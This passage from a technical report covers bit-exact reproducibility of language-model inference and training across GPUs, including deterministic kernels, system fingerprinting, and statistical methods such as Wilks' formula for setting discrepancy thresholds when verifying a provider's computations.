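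The multiplier could be far higher. Badash and colleagues' program, which they had not optimised for speed, took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. At that speed, Cankaya's daily sample would occupy about 16,000 such processors. Emulation will need much faster software before it is practical at this scale.

### Making different GPUs agree

Cooper and colleagues took the other approach and removed the differences at their source. In September 2026 they presented ReproFuse, a set of matrix multiplication kernels that return the same bits on the A100, L40S and H100. The kernels follow four rules, and the researchers switched these off one at a time to see what each contributes:

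- All arithmetic runs on the GPU's ordinary units, which follow IEEE 754. With tensor cores in the TF32 format instead, none of nine test multiplications agreed on all three GPUs.
- The shape of the matrices alone determines the kernel's settings. With autotuning, the GPUs selected the same settings for only three of the nine shapes, and two of the nine results differed.
- If a kernel splits a sum, it adds the parts in a fixed order. With atomic additions, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU.
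- For batches of up to 64 rows, the split doesn't depend on the batch size. With cuBLAS, changing the batch size altered an unchanged row in all 18 combinations.

In the test with tensor cores, the A100 and L40S returned the same bits for all nine multiplications, and the H100's results differed from theirs on all nine. This confirms that the tensor cores of the A100 and L40S can produce identical results if both GPUs run the same kernel, at least in TF32.

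ReproFuse covers the linear layers, which multiply the model's weights with its activations and make up most of the arithmetic. Attention, normalisation and the selection of tokens still use standard kernels in FP32. Cooper and colleagues tested three models on four sets of questions with greedy decoding:

| | Ordinary BF16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with differing texts between GPUs | 31 to 100% | 0 to 0.51% | 0 to 0.08% |
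| Model and question set combinations with any difference | 12 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

LayerCast, a method from Yuan and colleagues, also computes in FP32 but lets cuBLAS select the kernels. It makes the differences too small to change most tokens but rarely removes them.

The only remaining difference with ReproFuse was one token in a mathematics problem, which Cooper and colleagues traced through the network. The values on all three GPUs matched up to the first attention step, where the H100's values differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ because vLLM had selected a different attention kernel. The difference grew in later layers until it changed which of two nearly tied tokens was selected.

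Comparing only the texts would have hidden most of this effect. The gap between the two highest logits was identical at 98.4% of positions when comparing the A100 with the L40S, but at only 9.6% when comparing either of them with the H100. Fixing the linear layers therefore removed nearly all differences between the A100 and L40S, while the other kernels still made the H100 differ at most positions.

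ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast, partly because it reads the weights from memory in BF16 instead of FP32. But its kernels took 2.4 times as long as TF32 tensor-core versions for typical decode shapes and 5.6 times as long for typical prefill shapes. A provider that switched from tensor cores to ReproFuse would lose a lot of speed, especially on long prompts.

Avoiding rounding during a sum also removes the differences, because the order of addition then no longer matters. FP32 can add whole numbers in any order without error as long as no partial total exceeds 2²⁴. *CertiSum* uses this for training in MXFP4, a 4-bit format whose values are small multiples of a shared power of two. In a test with an 8-billion-weight model, 24 bits were enough to compute 99.2% of the matrix multiplication outputs without rounding. The software checks which outputs qualify and recomputes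 the rest exactly.

With this method, 200 training steps gave the same bits on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200. The steps took 12 to 61% longer than in ordinary MXFP4 training with large inputs, and 15 to 77% longer with smaller ones. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids floating-point numbers and obtains identical language-model outputs on ARM and x86 processors. Both methods prescribe the arithmetic in advance, so neither can verify a computation that a provider has already run with ordinary kernels.

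### Identifying a system from its answers

Systematic differences can also reveal which system produced a text. In May 2026, Wimbauer and colleagues presented a classifier that did this for 30 systems. They prompted the model to recall a rare word, answer yes or no, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times. The classifier received only simple features of the answers, such as whether the answer was yes.

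With greedy decoding, as few as 113 prompts were enough for a perfect score on engine, attention implementation and GPU model. At higher temperatures, random sampling hid part of the pattern, even though the classifier could use 50 answers to each prompt. The table gives its average accuracy for three models:

| Component | Random guessing | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.9 |
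|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention implementation | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| GPU model | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The perfect score is partly due to determinism, because the classifier had already seen answers from the same 30 systems. In a harder test, the classifier was trained with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 and tested with 256. Depending on the language model, it identified the engine with 90 to 99% accuracy, the attention implementation with 77 to 97% and the GPU model with 68 to 97%.

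The three components were also not independent. Three of the six attention implementations occurred with only one engine, so recognising one of them could also reveal the engine.

A verifier could use this method to check a provider's claim about its GPU or engine without seeing any logits. But the verifier would need to know the model and system prompt, and to have run each candidate system itself. If the provider used a GPU missing from the training data, the classifier would misidentify it, so an unexpected result would be a reason to investigate but wouldn't prove cheating.

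### What repeated runs can measure

Repeating a run in a deterministic configuration adds no information about other configurations. Cankaya's comparison of seven GPU products used 70 runs. One run per product would have been enough to measure all the distances between them, and the other 63 only confirmed that each product was deterministic. New inputs are more useful than repetitions, because the distance between two configurations can vary between prompts. To learn about a new configuration, the verifier has to run it or emulate it exactly.

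Finding out whether a configuration is deterministic still requires repeated runs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs of a fixed model gave the same tokens as the first run and four did not. If runs deviate independently at that rate, a single repetition would miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten repetitions would miss it 11% of the time. The paper attributes the variation to the order of floating-point operations, but this is a conjecture because it has not identified the kernel responsible.

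### The record needed for an exact match

For inference without atomic additions, Cankaya lists five facts that a prover has to record:

1. the GPU model;
2. the exact weights, in the number format used;
3. how the model was divided among GPUs, separately for prefill and decode;
4. the versions of CUDA, PyTorch, the attention software and any quantization library, along with any custom kernels;
5. the batch size in every forward pass and, if a pass mixes prefill and decode, the phase and length of each request.

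Batch-invariant kernels let a verifier reproduce outputs without knowing the batch size, but they also prevent the verifier from detecting a false batch size in the outputs. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results depend on a property the verifier wants to check.

The list covers only the arithmetic. To reproduce sampled text, the verifier also needs the temperature, the random seed, the sampling procedure and the exact input tokens, including any that the software adds. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of the problems gave different texts on different GPUs, but none did once they held the date constant. If the software uses autotuning, the prover should also record the selected kernels, because a new search may select others.

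Cankaya proposes hashing one tensor near the end of the computation, such as the last layer's output for the last token of a long text, so the prover doesn't need to store all the intermediate results. An earlier difference will usually change this tensor, and any change in the tensor changes the hash.

### When facts are missing

A hash can confirm an exact match, but it doesn't show how far apart two results are. If the prover records the wrong library version by mistake, the hashes will probably differ, just as they would if the prover had used another model. To distinguish these cases, the verifier needs the tensor itself or a compressed version that preserves distances.

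The verifier can sometimes find a missing fact by trial. If it knows only that the batch size of one prefill pass was at most 64, it can try all 64 values. Decode is much harder, because the batch size can change at every token and each step affects the stored keys and values that later steps use. A text of 100 tokens has up to 64¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of batch sizes. A separate hash for every token would let the verifier find the batch sizes one step at a time, with at most 6,400 trials.

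Other facts may be impossible to recover. A provider may use secret kernels, refuse to name its hardware, or have run the model before anyone asked for a record. In these cases, a verifier that insists on an exact match would reject honest providers, so it has to accept small deviations within a tolerance.

Knowing most of the facts may not narrow this tolerance much. Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that changing only the batch size can cause almost as much variation as changing both the type and number of GPUs. If this holds more widely, a verifier who lacks only the batch size needs almost as wide a tolerance as one who also lacks the GPU type. Most of the benefit would then come from recording the last missing fact, because the verifier could require an exact match instead of using a tolerance.

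## How many reference replicas a verifier needs

A verifier who can't demand an exact match needs an acceptance threshold, and has to base it on a limited number of reference runs. It can add four kinds of runs, which provide different information:

| More of these | show how results vary with | but not with |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of one input in one configuration | atomic additions and autotuning | inputs or configurations |
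| Inputs | the content and length of the text | GPU models or library versions |
| Training checkpoints | the stage of training | GPU models or library versions |
| Configurations | GPU models, software, batch sizes and parallelism | inputs |

A thousand prompts run on both an H100 and an A100 describe that pair well, but they don't describe a third GPU.

The verifier should also define one measurement to match the decision it will make later. If it accepts or rejects each text separately, one measurement is the discrepancy for one text. If it judges a provider by the average discrepancy over 20 texts, one measurement is that average, so 20 texts provide only one measurement.

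### The largest honest discrepancy as the threshold

A simple method is to measure n honest discrepancies and use the largest as the threshold. The formula for n goes back to the statistician S. S. Wilks. Let p be the coverage, which is the share of all honest discrepancies that the threshold should accept, and let q be the value below which that share lies. A random honest discrepancy is below q with probability p, so n independent ones are all below q with probability pⁿ. Only in that case is the threshold too low. The verifier therefore reaches a confidence of C if 1 − pⁿ ≥ C, which means

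n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(p).

For a coverage and confidence of 95% each, the formula gives 58.4, so the verifier needs 59 measurements:

| Coverage | Confidence | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 22 |
| 95% | 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |
| 99% | 99% | 459 |

The 95% confidence means that if many verifiers each took 59 measurements, about 95% of their thresholds would accept at least 95% of honest results. The formula works for any shape of distribution. It sets only an upper limit, which suits verification because an unusually small discrepancy is not a sign of cheating. Karvonen and colleagues likewise treat a provider as suspicious only if its scores are higher than the honest pool's.

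Nuclear engineers use the same formula to decide how many reactor simulations they need. According to *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, it is popular in that field because it is simple and fits existing regulation. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that the limit from 59 runs tends to lie well above the true 95th percentile. On average, a fraction n/(n + 1) of the distribution lies below the largest of n measurements, which is 98.3% for n = 59.

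A limit that is too high errs on the safe side in reactor safety, but in verification it lets a dishonest prover deviate further without being detected. More measurements reduce the excess slightly. The second-largest of 93 measurements also provides 95% coverage with 95% confidence, and it covers 97.9% on average.

### Testing a finished threshold

The same calculation gives the number of new honest runs a verifier needs to test a threshold it has already set. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, use it to work out how many times a developer must repeat a fine-tuning procedure to show that it rarely produces a model below a required score. Their runs differ in random seed rather than in rounding, which does not change the calculation. They recommend 22 or 59 runs, and 459 for stricter uses.

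If none of N runs fails, the failure rate is, with confidence C, at most

1 − (1 − C)^(1/N).

Five runs without a failure therefore show, with 90% confidence, only that the failure rate is at most 37%. Yao and colleagues had no false alarms in 1,000 honest inputs, so their false-alarm rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limit holds only if the inputs are independent, and only for the configurations tested.

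The minimum number of runs is enough only if every run succeeds. Choi and colleagues consider a procedure that fails in 5% of runs, against an allowed limit of 10%. The procedure is acceptable, but 22 runs would show this only 32% of the time, and 59 runs 43% of the time. It takes 128 runs to have an 80% chance of showing it. A verifier whose threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have the same difficulty showing that the rate is below 10%.

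Choi and colleagues also require the developer to choose the number of runs in advance, because a developer who keeps adding runs until the result looks good has several chances to be wrong. If the developer plans a second test in case the first fails, the permitted error has to cover both tests, so a total error of 10% could be split into 5% for each.

### Many checks against one threshold

A threshold with 99% coverage can still reject many honest provers if the verifier uses it often. Suppose the verifier takes the largest of n honest discrepancies as its threshold and later makes m honest checks. If all n + m measurements are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the largest of them all is among the m later checks with probability

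m / (n + m).

If there are no ties, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1.7% with 59 reference measurements and one later check, and 50% with 59 later checks. A verifier who checks one segment in each of 200 training epochs against the largest of 299 reference measurements has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce this to 1%, the verifier would need 19,800 reference measurements.

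Allowing a few exceptions is much cheaper. The probability that at least two later checks exceed the threshold is

m(m − 1) / [(n + m)(n + m − 1)],

because the two largest measurements of all must then be among the later checks. Each further exception adds one factor of the same kind. With 299 reference measurements and 200 checks, the chance of five or more exceptions is about 1%. The verifier could therefore accept up to four, but a dishonest prover could then falsify a few segments without being rejected. The calculation also fails if large discrepancies occur together, for instance because one honest prover uses an unusual kernel at every step.

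*Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes a more elaborate way to handle many checks. A trusted CPU recomputes a random 10% of a GPU's training steps and adds the observed discrepancies to a running total. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the CPU repeats the step in FP64 and counts the event. It stops the training if the FP64 result also differs too much, or if either the total or the count exceeds its limit. These limits allow an honest run a few difficult steps but prevent a dishonest GPU from using the full tolerance at every step. Honest discrepancies also add up, so a longer run needs new limits.

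### Why published samples are smaller than they look

All these formulas assume independent measurements, or at least exchangeable ones. The next table applies the formula for n to two published designs as if their measurements were independent:

| Design | Measurements | Coverage with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suliman and colleagues | 10 repeats of each training step | 74% |
| Yao and colleagues | 50 inputs | 94% |
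| Yao and colleagues | 300 comparisons (50 inputs on 6 pairs of GPUs) | 99% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4 GPU models | 47% |

The last three rows describe the same experiment, but the coverage ranges from 47% to 99% depending on what one counts. For a verifier checking new inputs on the same four GPU models, the relevant sample is the 50 inputs. For a new GPU model, there are only four measurements, and even the 47% assumes that Yao and colleagues drew the four models at random from all those in use.

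The 300 comparisons aren't independent in either case. Each input gives six comparisons from only four outputs. If an element has the values a, b, c and d on the four GPUs, the differences a − b, b − c and c − d determine the other three. An input that causes a large discrepancy on one pair of GPUs is also likely to cause one on other pairs.

Suliman and colleagues ran all ten repeats with the same GPU, library and training data. With deterministic settings, nine of the repeats added no information about the size of the discrepancy.

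Comparisons with the same reference run can also depend on each other. *Seal, Then Sample* reports ten setups of the same model, with three runs after each. The second and third runs were each compared with the first, giving 20 comparisons. Four of these showed a difference, two of them after the same setup. If the first run after that setup was the unusual one, the count includes one event twice. There are too few data to tell, because four differences placed at random among the 20 comparisons would put two in the same setup 31% of the time.

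### Variation within and between configurations

A verifier can estimate how much the dependence matters by splitting the variation into two parts. Suppose the discrepancy for input j on configuration i is

yᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + eᵢⱼ,

where μ is the overall average, bᵢ is the amount by which the configuration's average differs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the variation between inputs on that configuration. If the variances of b and e are σ_b² and σ_e², two measurements on the same configuration have the correlation

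ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²).

For the purpose of estimating the average μ, k inputs on each of G configurations are then worth about

Gk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent measurements. With four GPU models, 50 inputs on each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 measurements are worth 200/25.5, or about 8. More inputs barely help. Even 500 per GPU would still be worth about 8, because the number can't exceed G/ρ. If the verifier instead spread the same 200 measurements over eight GPU models, with 25 inputs on each, they would be worth about 15.

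These figures apply only to the average. The largest discrepancy depends on the shape of the distribution, so the verifier can't use 8 as n in the formula for the threshold. The example also assumes different inputs on each GPU. If every GPU runs the same 50 inputs, as in the design by Yao and colleagues, an unusual set of inputs affects all the averages in the same way.

The correlation varies between models. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the honest configurations for Llama 3.1 8B were so similar that running more inputs on any of them is useful. Those for Qwen3-30B-A3B differed widely. Hundreds of thousands of tokens made the result for each configuration fairly precise, but there were only five configurations.

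A verifier who measures only a few configurations also gets a poor estimate of σ_b. If configuration averages follow a normal distribution and the verifier measures four of them precisely, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. A verifier who sees little variation between four GPUs therefore can't rule out much larger variation among other GPUs.

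If adding a configuration is expensive, the verifier also has to decide how to divide its budget. Suppose setting up a configuration costs as much as running r inputs. The most precise average for a given budget comes from using

k = √(r × σ_e² / σ_b²)

inputs per configuration. If the two variances are equal and a setup costs as much as 25 inputs, the best number is five. The verifier would then spend most of its money on new configurations.

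### Other ways to set a threshold

Instead of using the largest measurement directly, a verifier can make further assumptions and use fewer replicas:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Largest of n discrepancies | New results are random draws from the same population |
| Normal tolerance limit | The same, and the population has a normal distribution |
| Safety factor | New honest results exceed the old ones by no more than the factor |
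| Leave-one-GPU-out test | A new GPU differs from the tested ones about as much as they differ from one another |

NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a manual for statistical software, describes a method that assumes a normal distribution alongside the distribution-free one. The normal method sets the threshold at the average of the measurements plus k standard deviations, where k depends on the coverage, the confidence and the number of measurements. With few measurements, k is large because both the average and the standard deviation are uncertain.

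Discrepancies can't be negative and often vary by powers of ten, so the normal distribution may fit their logarithms better. Suppose the logarithms to base 10 have an average of −6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For a coverage and confidence of 95% each, the thresholds are:

| Measurements | Factor k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.14 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 2.91 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 50 | 2.07 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
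| Unlimited | 1.64 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Four measurements are enough to calculate a limit, but that limit is 11 times as high as the one perfect knowledge would give. The method also fails if some results match exactly, because their difference is zero and zero has no logarithm.

A more serious problem is that honest discrepancies may not follow a normal distribution on any scale. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reports rare steps whose discrepancies are about ten times larger than usual. If these make up 1% of steps, a sample of 59 steps has a 55% chance of missing them all. The verifier would then underestimate the standard deviation and set the threshold too low.

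Choi and colleagues observed a similar effect in their fine-tuning runs, where most models worked well and a few failed completely. They tested a rule under which a procedure passes if its average score minus two standard deviations is above the required minimum. Under this rule, 16 of 36 procedures passed after five runs but only 11 passed after 59, because small samples often contained no failed run. Under the rule that counts failures, none passed after five runs and nine passed after 59.

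Safety factors, such as the 3 in *TAO* and the 10 in *SciCheck*, are common because they are easy to apply. Sarkar describes an earlier rule by El Arar and colleagues that adds 20% to the largest error in 100,000 trials. Sarkar chose a factor of 1.5 in advance and left comparing factors between 1.25 and 2 to future work.

Multiplying the threshold by a fixed factor reduces false alarms more when large discrepancies become rare quickly. If the chance of exceeding a value is inversely proportional to the square of that value, tripling the threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to a ninth. With 59 independent measurements, the chance that the next honest result exceeds the threshold would then fall from 1.7% to 0.2%. If the chance is inversely proportional to the value itself, tripling the threshold cuts the rate only to a third. A sample of 59 contains too few large values to distinguish these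 cases reliably.

A leave-one-GPU-out test gives the safety factor some empirical basis. The verifier calibrates the threshold without one GPU model, checks that model's honest results against it, and repeats this for every model. If the threshold is the largest discrepancy among the remaining models, with no safety factor, the GPU with the largest discrepancy overall always fails, so the useful result is how far it exceeds the threshold.

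Karvonen and colleagues' figures for four vLLM configurations allow a rough version of this test. For Llama, the highest 99.9th percentile was 0.15 and the next was 0.14, so a factor of 1.1 would have been enough. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the highest was 4.02, on a single A100, and the next was 0.75. A verifier who had not tested the single-A100 configuration would have needed a factor of 5.4, so the factor of 3 used by Yao and colleagues would have been too small.

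The test can't have a low false-alarm rate when the verifier has tested only a few GPU models. If four tested models and one new model are exchangeable, the new one has a 20% chance of having the largest discrepancy of the five. To reduce this chance to 5%, the verifier would have to test 19 models.

### Hardware outside the sample

Every method so far requires some connection between the tested hardware and the prover's. The textbook chapter *Distribution-Free Statistical Intervals* stresses that even methods that assume nothing about the distribution's shape still assume random sampling from the population of interest. An engineer simulating a reactor can have a computer draw the inputs at random, but a verifier tests the GPUs it can buy or rent, and a prover may use one that was not on sale when the verifier calibrated.

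If 10% of honest provers use a GPU model that is missing from the sample, and their discrepancies always exceed the threshold, the verifier will reject at least 10% of honest provers, whether it used 59 or 59,000 reference runs. The formula for n doesn't account for this because it applies only to the population the measurements came from.

The safety factors in use don't solve the problem either. In the LeNet tests by Suliman and colleagues, changing the GPU raised the error about tenfold with autotuning, so only the factor of 10 would have been close to sufficient. With deterministic settings, the error on the original GPU was zero, and multiplying zero by any safety factor still gives a threshold of zero. A leave-one-GPU-out test would have revealed both problems, but it requires a second GPU and can't show how a third would behave.

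Choi and colleagues show that a large sample of runs can describe one task correctly and still mislead about another. One of their procedures, which fine-tunes a language model to recognise false answers, had no failures in 59 runs. When they applied it to dialogues instead of questions and answers, 20 of 29 runs failed.

Testing a threshold on new runs helps only with the kinds of variation in those runs. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* describes such a test for one of its model families. After fixing the thresholds, the developers trained with a new random seed and calculated a false-alarm probability of at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This number is so small because it covers only the random choice of steps to check in that one run, not the probability that a future honest run will fail. By the formula for runs without failures, a single successful run shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate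 is at most 95%.

The paper itself makes this distinction and reports no false-alarm estimate for the other model families, which had no separate test run. It requires a new calibration for every new GPU family or change to the trusted reference software. When the GPU's own training software changes, it first requires testing whether the old limits still hold.

### Whether thresholds settle as replicas are added

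No published study appears to measure how an acceptance threshold changes as GPU models or library versions are added one at a time. Yao and colleagues come closest with their running medians over 50 inputs, but those don't show how the largest value stabilizes or what a fifth GPU would change. Sarkar leaves testing on separate runs to future work, even for a single GPU model.

The results from Karvonen and colleagues give a crude picture. If a verifier starts with one H200 and adds four H200s, four A100s, one A100 and finally the Transformers library, the largest 99.9th percentile develops as follows:

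| Model | 1 configuration | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 4.02 | 5.24 |

For Llama, the value changed little after the second configuration. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the third configuration made little difference, but the fourth raised the value more than fivefold. A verifier who stopped adding configurations as soon as a new one made little difference would have stopped too early for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

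The maximum of a set of measurements can keep rising as more are added. After 50 exchangeable inputs, another 50 have a 50% chance of producing a new maximum, and after 1,000, another 1,000 have the same chance. How much the maximum rises is therefore more informative than whether it rises. To measure this across hardware, researchers could run the same inputs on a dozen or more GPU models, add the models one at a time in many random orders, and record how much each addition raises the threshold.

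### A plan for known hardware

Suppose a prover says it ran a language model on A100s and gives its software versions and layout. The verifier plans to check 20 random texts with teacher forcing. It can rent an A100 for calibration but will run later checks on its own H100.

1. **Test for run-to-run nondeterminism.** The verifier runs one text 59 times in the prover's configuration, restarting the software each time and using more than one machine. If all 59 results agree, it can be 95% confident that at most 5% of restarts would differ, provided that deviations occur independently. It repeats the test for short and long texts, because they may use different kernels.
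2. **Look for an exact match if possible.** If the results agree and the prover's records are complete, the verifier can do the checks on a rented A100 and needs no threshold.
3. **Calibrate the pair of GPUs.** Otherwise, the verifier runs 299 new texts on both the A100 and the H100, once each. The texts should resemble the prover's in length and subject. The largest of the 299 discrepancies provides 99% coverage with 95% confidence.
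4. **Check the prover's 20 texts.** For an honest prover, the chance that at least one exceeds the threshold is 20/319, or 6.3%. The chance that two or more do is 0.4%. The verifier can therefore reject the prover after two exceptions. After one, it reruns that text on an A100.

The calibration takes 598 runs. Repeating each text ten times would take ten times as many. Even if the configuration is not deterministic, more texts are usually more useful than more repeats, because each new text samples both the variation between texts and the variation between runs.

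For training, the verifier uses individual steps instead of texts. It should take them from the beginning, middle and end of training, and from several reference runs, because 299 steps from one run could give a precise but unrepresentative threshold.

### A plan for unknown hardware

If the prover does not reveal its configuration, the verifier must first list the configurations it will accept. Suppose the list again contains 192 configurations, 64 for each of three GPU models, and the verifier judges the prover by its average discrepancy over 20 texts.

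1. **Draw configurations at random.** For 95% coverage of the list with 95% confidence, 49 configurations are enough. This is fewer than 59 because the list is finite. Taking 17 for each GPU model gives 51 and represents all three models equally. If provers use some configurations more than others, the verifier can give those a higher chance of selection.
2. **Imitate the later check.** The verifier runs 20 texts on each selected configuration and on its own reference machine, and calculates the average discrepancy. Each configuration thus gives one measurement. New texts for each configuration keep the measurements more independent, at a cost of 2,040 runs. Using the same 20 texts throughout would take only 1,040, but an unusual selection of texts could then distort the whole calibration.
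3. **Set the threshold and leave out each GPU model in turn.** The largest of the 51 averages is the threshold. If the results of one GPU model far exceed a threshold calculated from the other two, an unlisted GPU could do the same.
4. **Test the threshold.** The verifier draws 22 of the remaining 141 configurations and runs 20 new texts on each. If none exceeds the threshold, it can be 90% confident that the false-alarm rate for the listed configurations is at most 10%. It has to choose the number 22 beforehand.

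Even with this plan, the verifier can't treat every result above the threshold as proof of cheating, because the prover may be using hardware that is not on the list. The verifier should ask for the prover's configuration and rerun the computation on it. Yao and colleagues suggest a similar procedure for new devices and software, in which the parties resolve the dispute and then update the thresholds for that class of configuration.

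The verifier has to measure the new configuration itself before it accepts a wider threshold. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could name a rare GPU to explain any discrepancy. If the verifier now knows the prover's configuration, it should apply the new threshold only to that configuration, so that one unusual GPU doesn't loosen the check for everyone else. If the verifier can't obtain the hardware, it can use calculated worst-case bounds where the arithmetic follows IEEE 754, although these allow much larger deviations.
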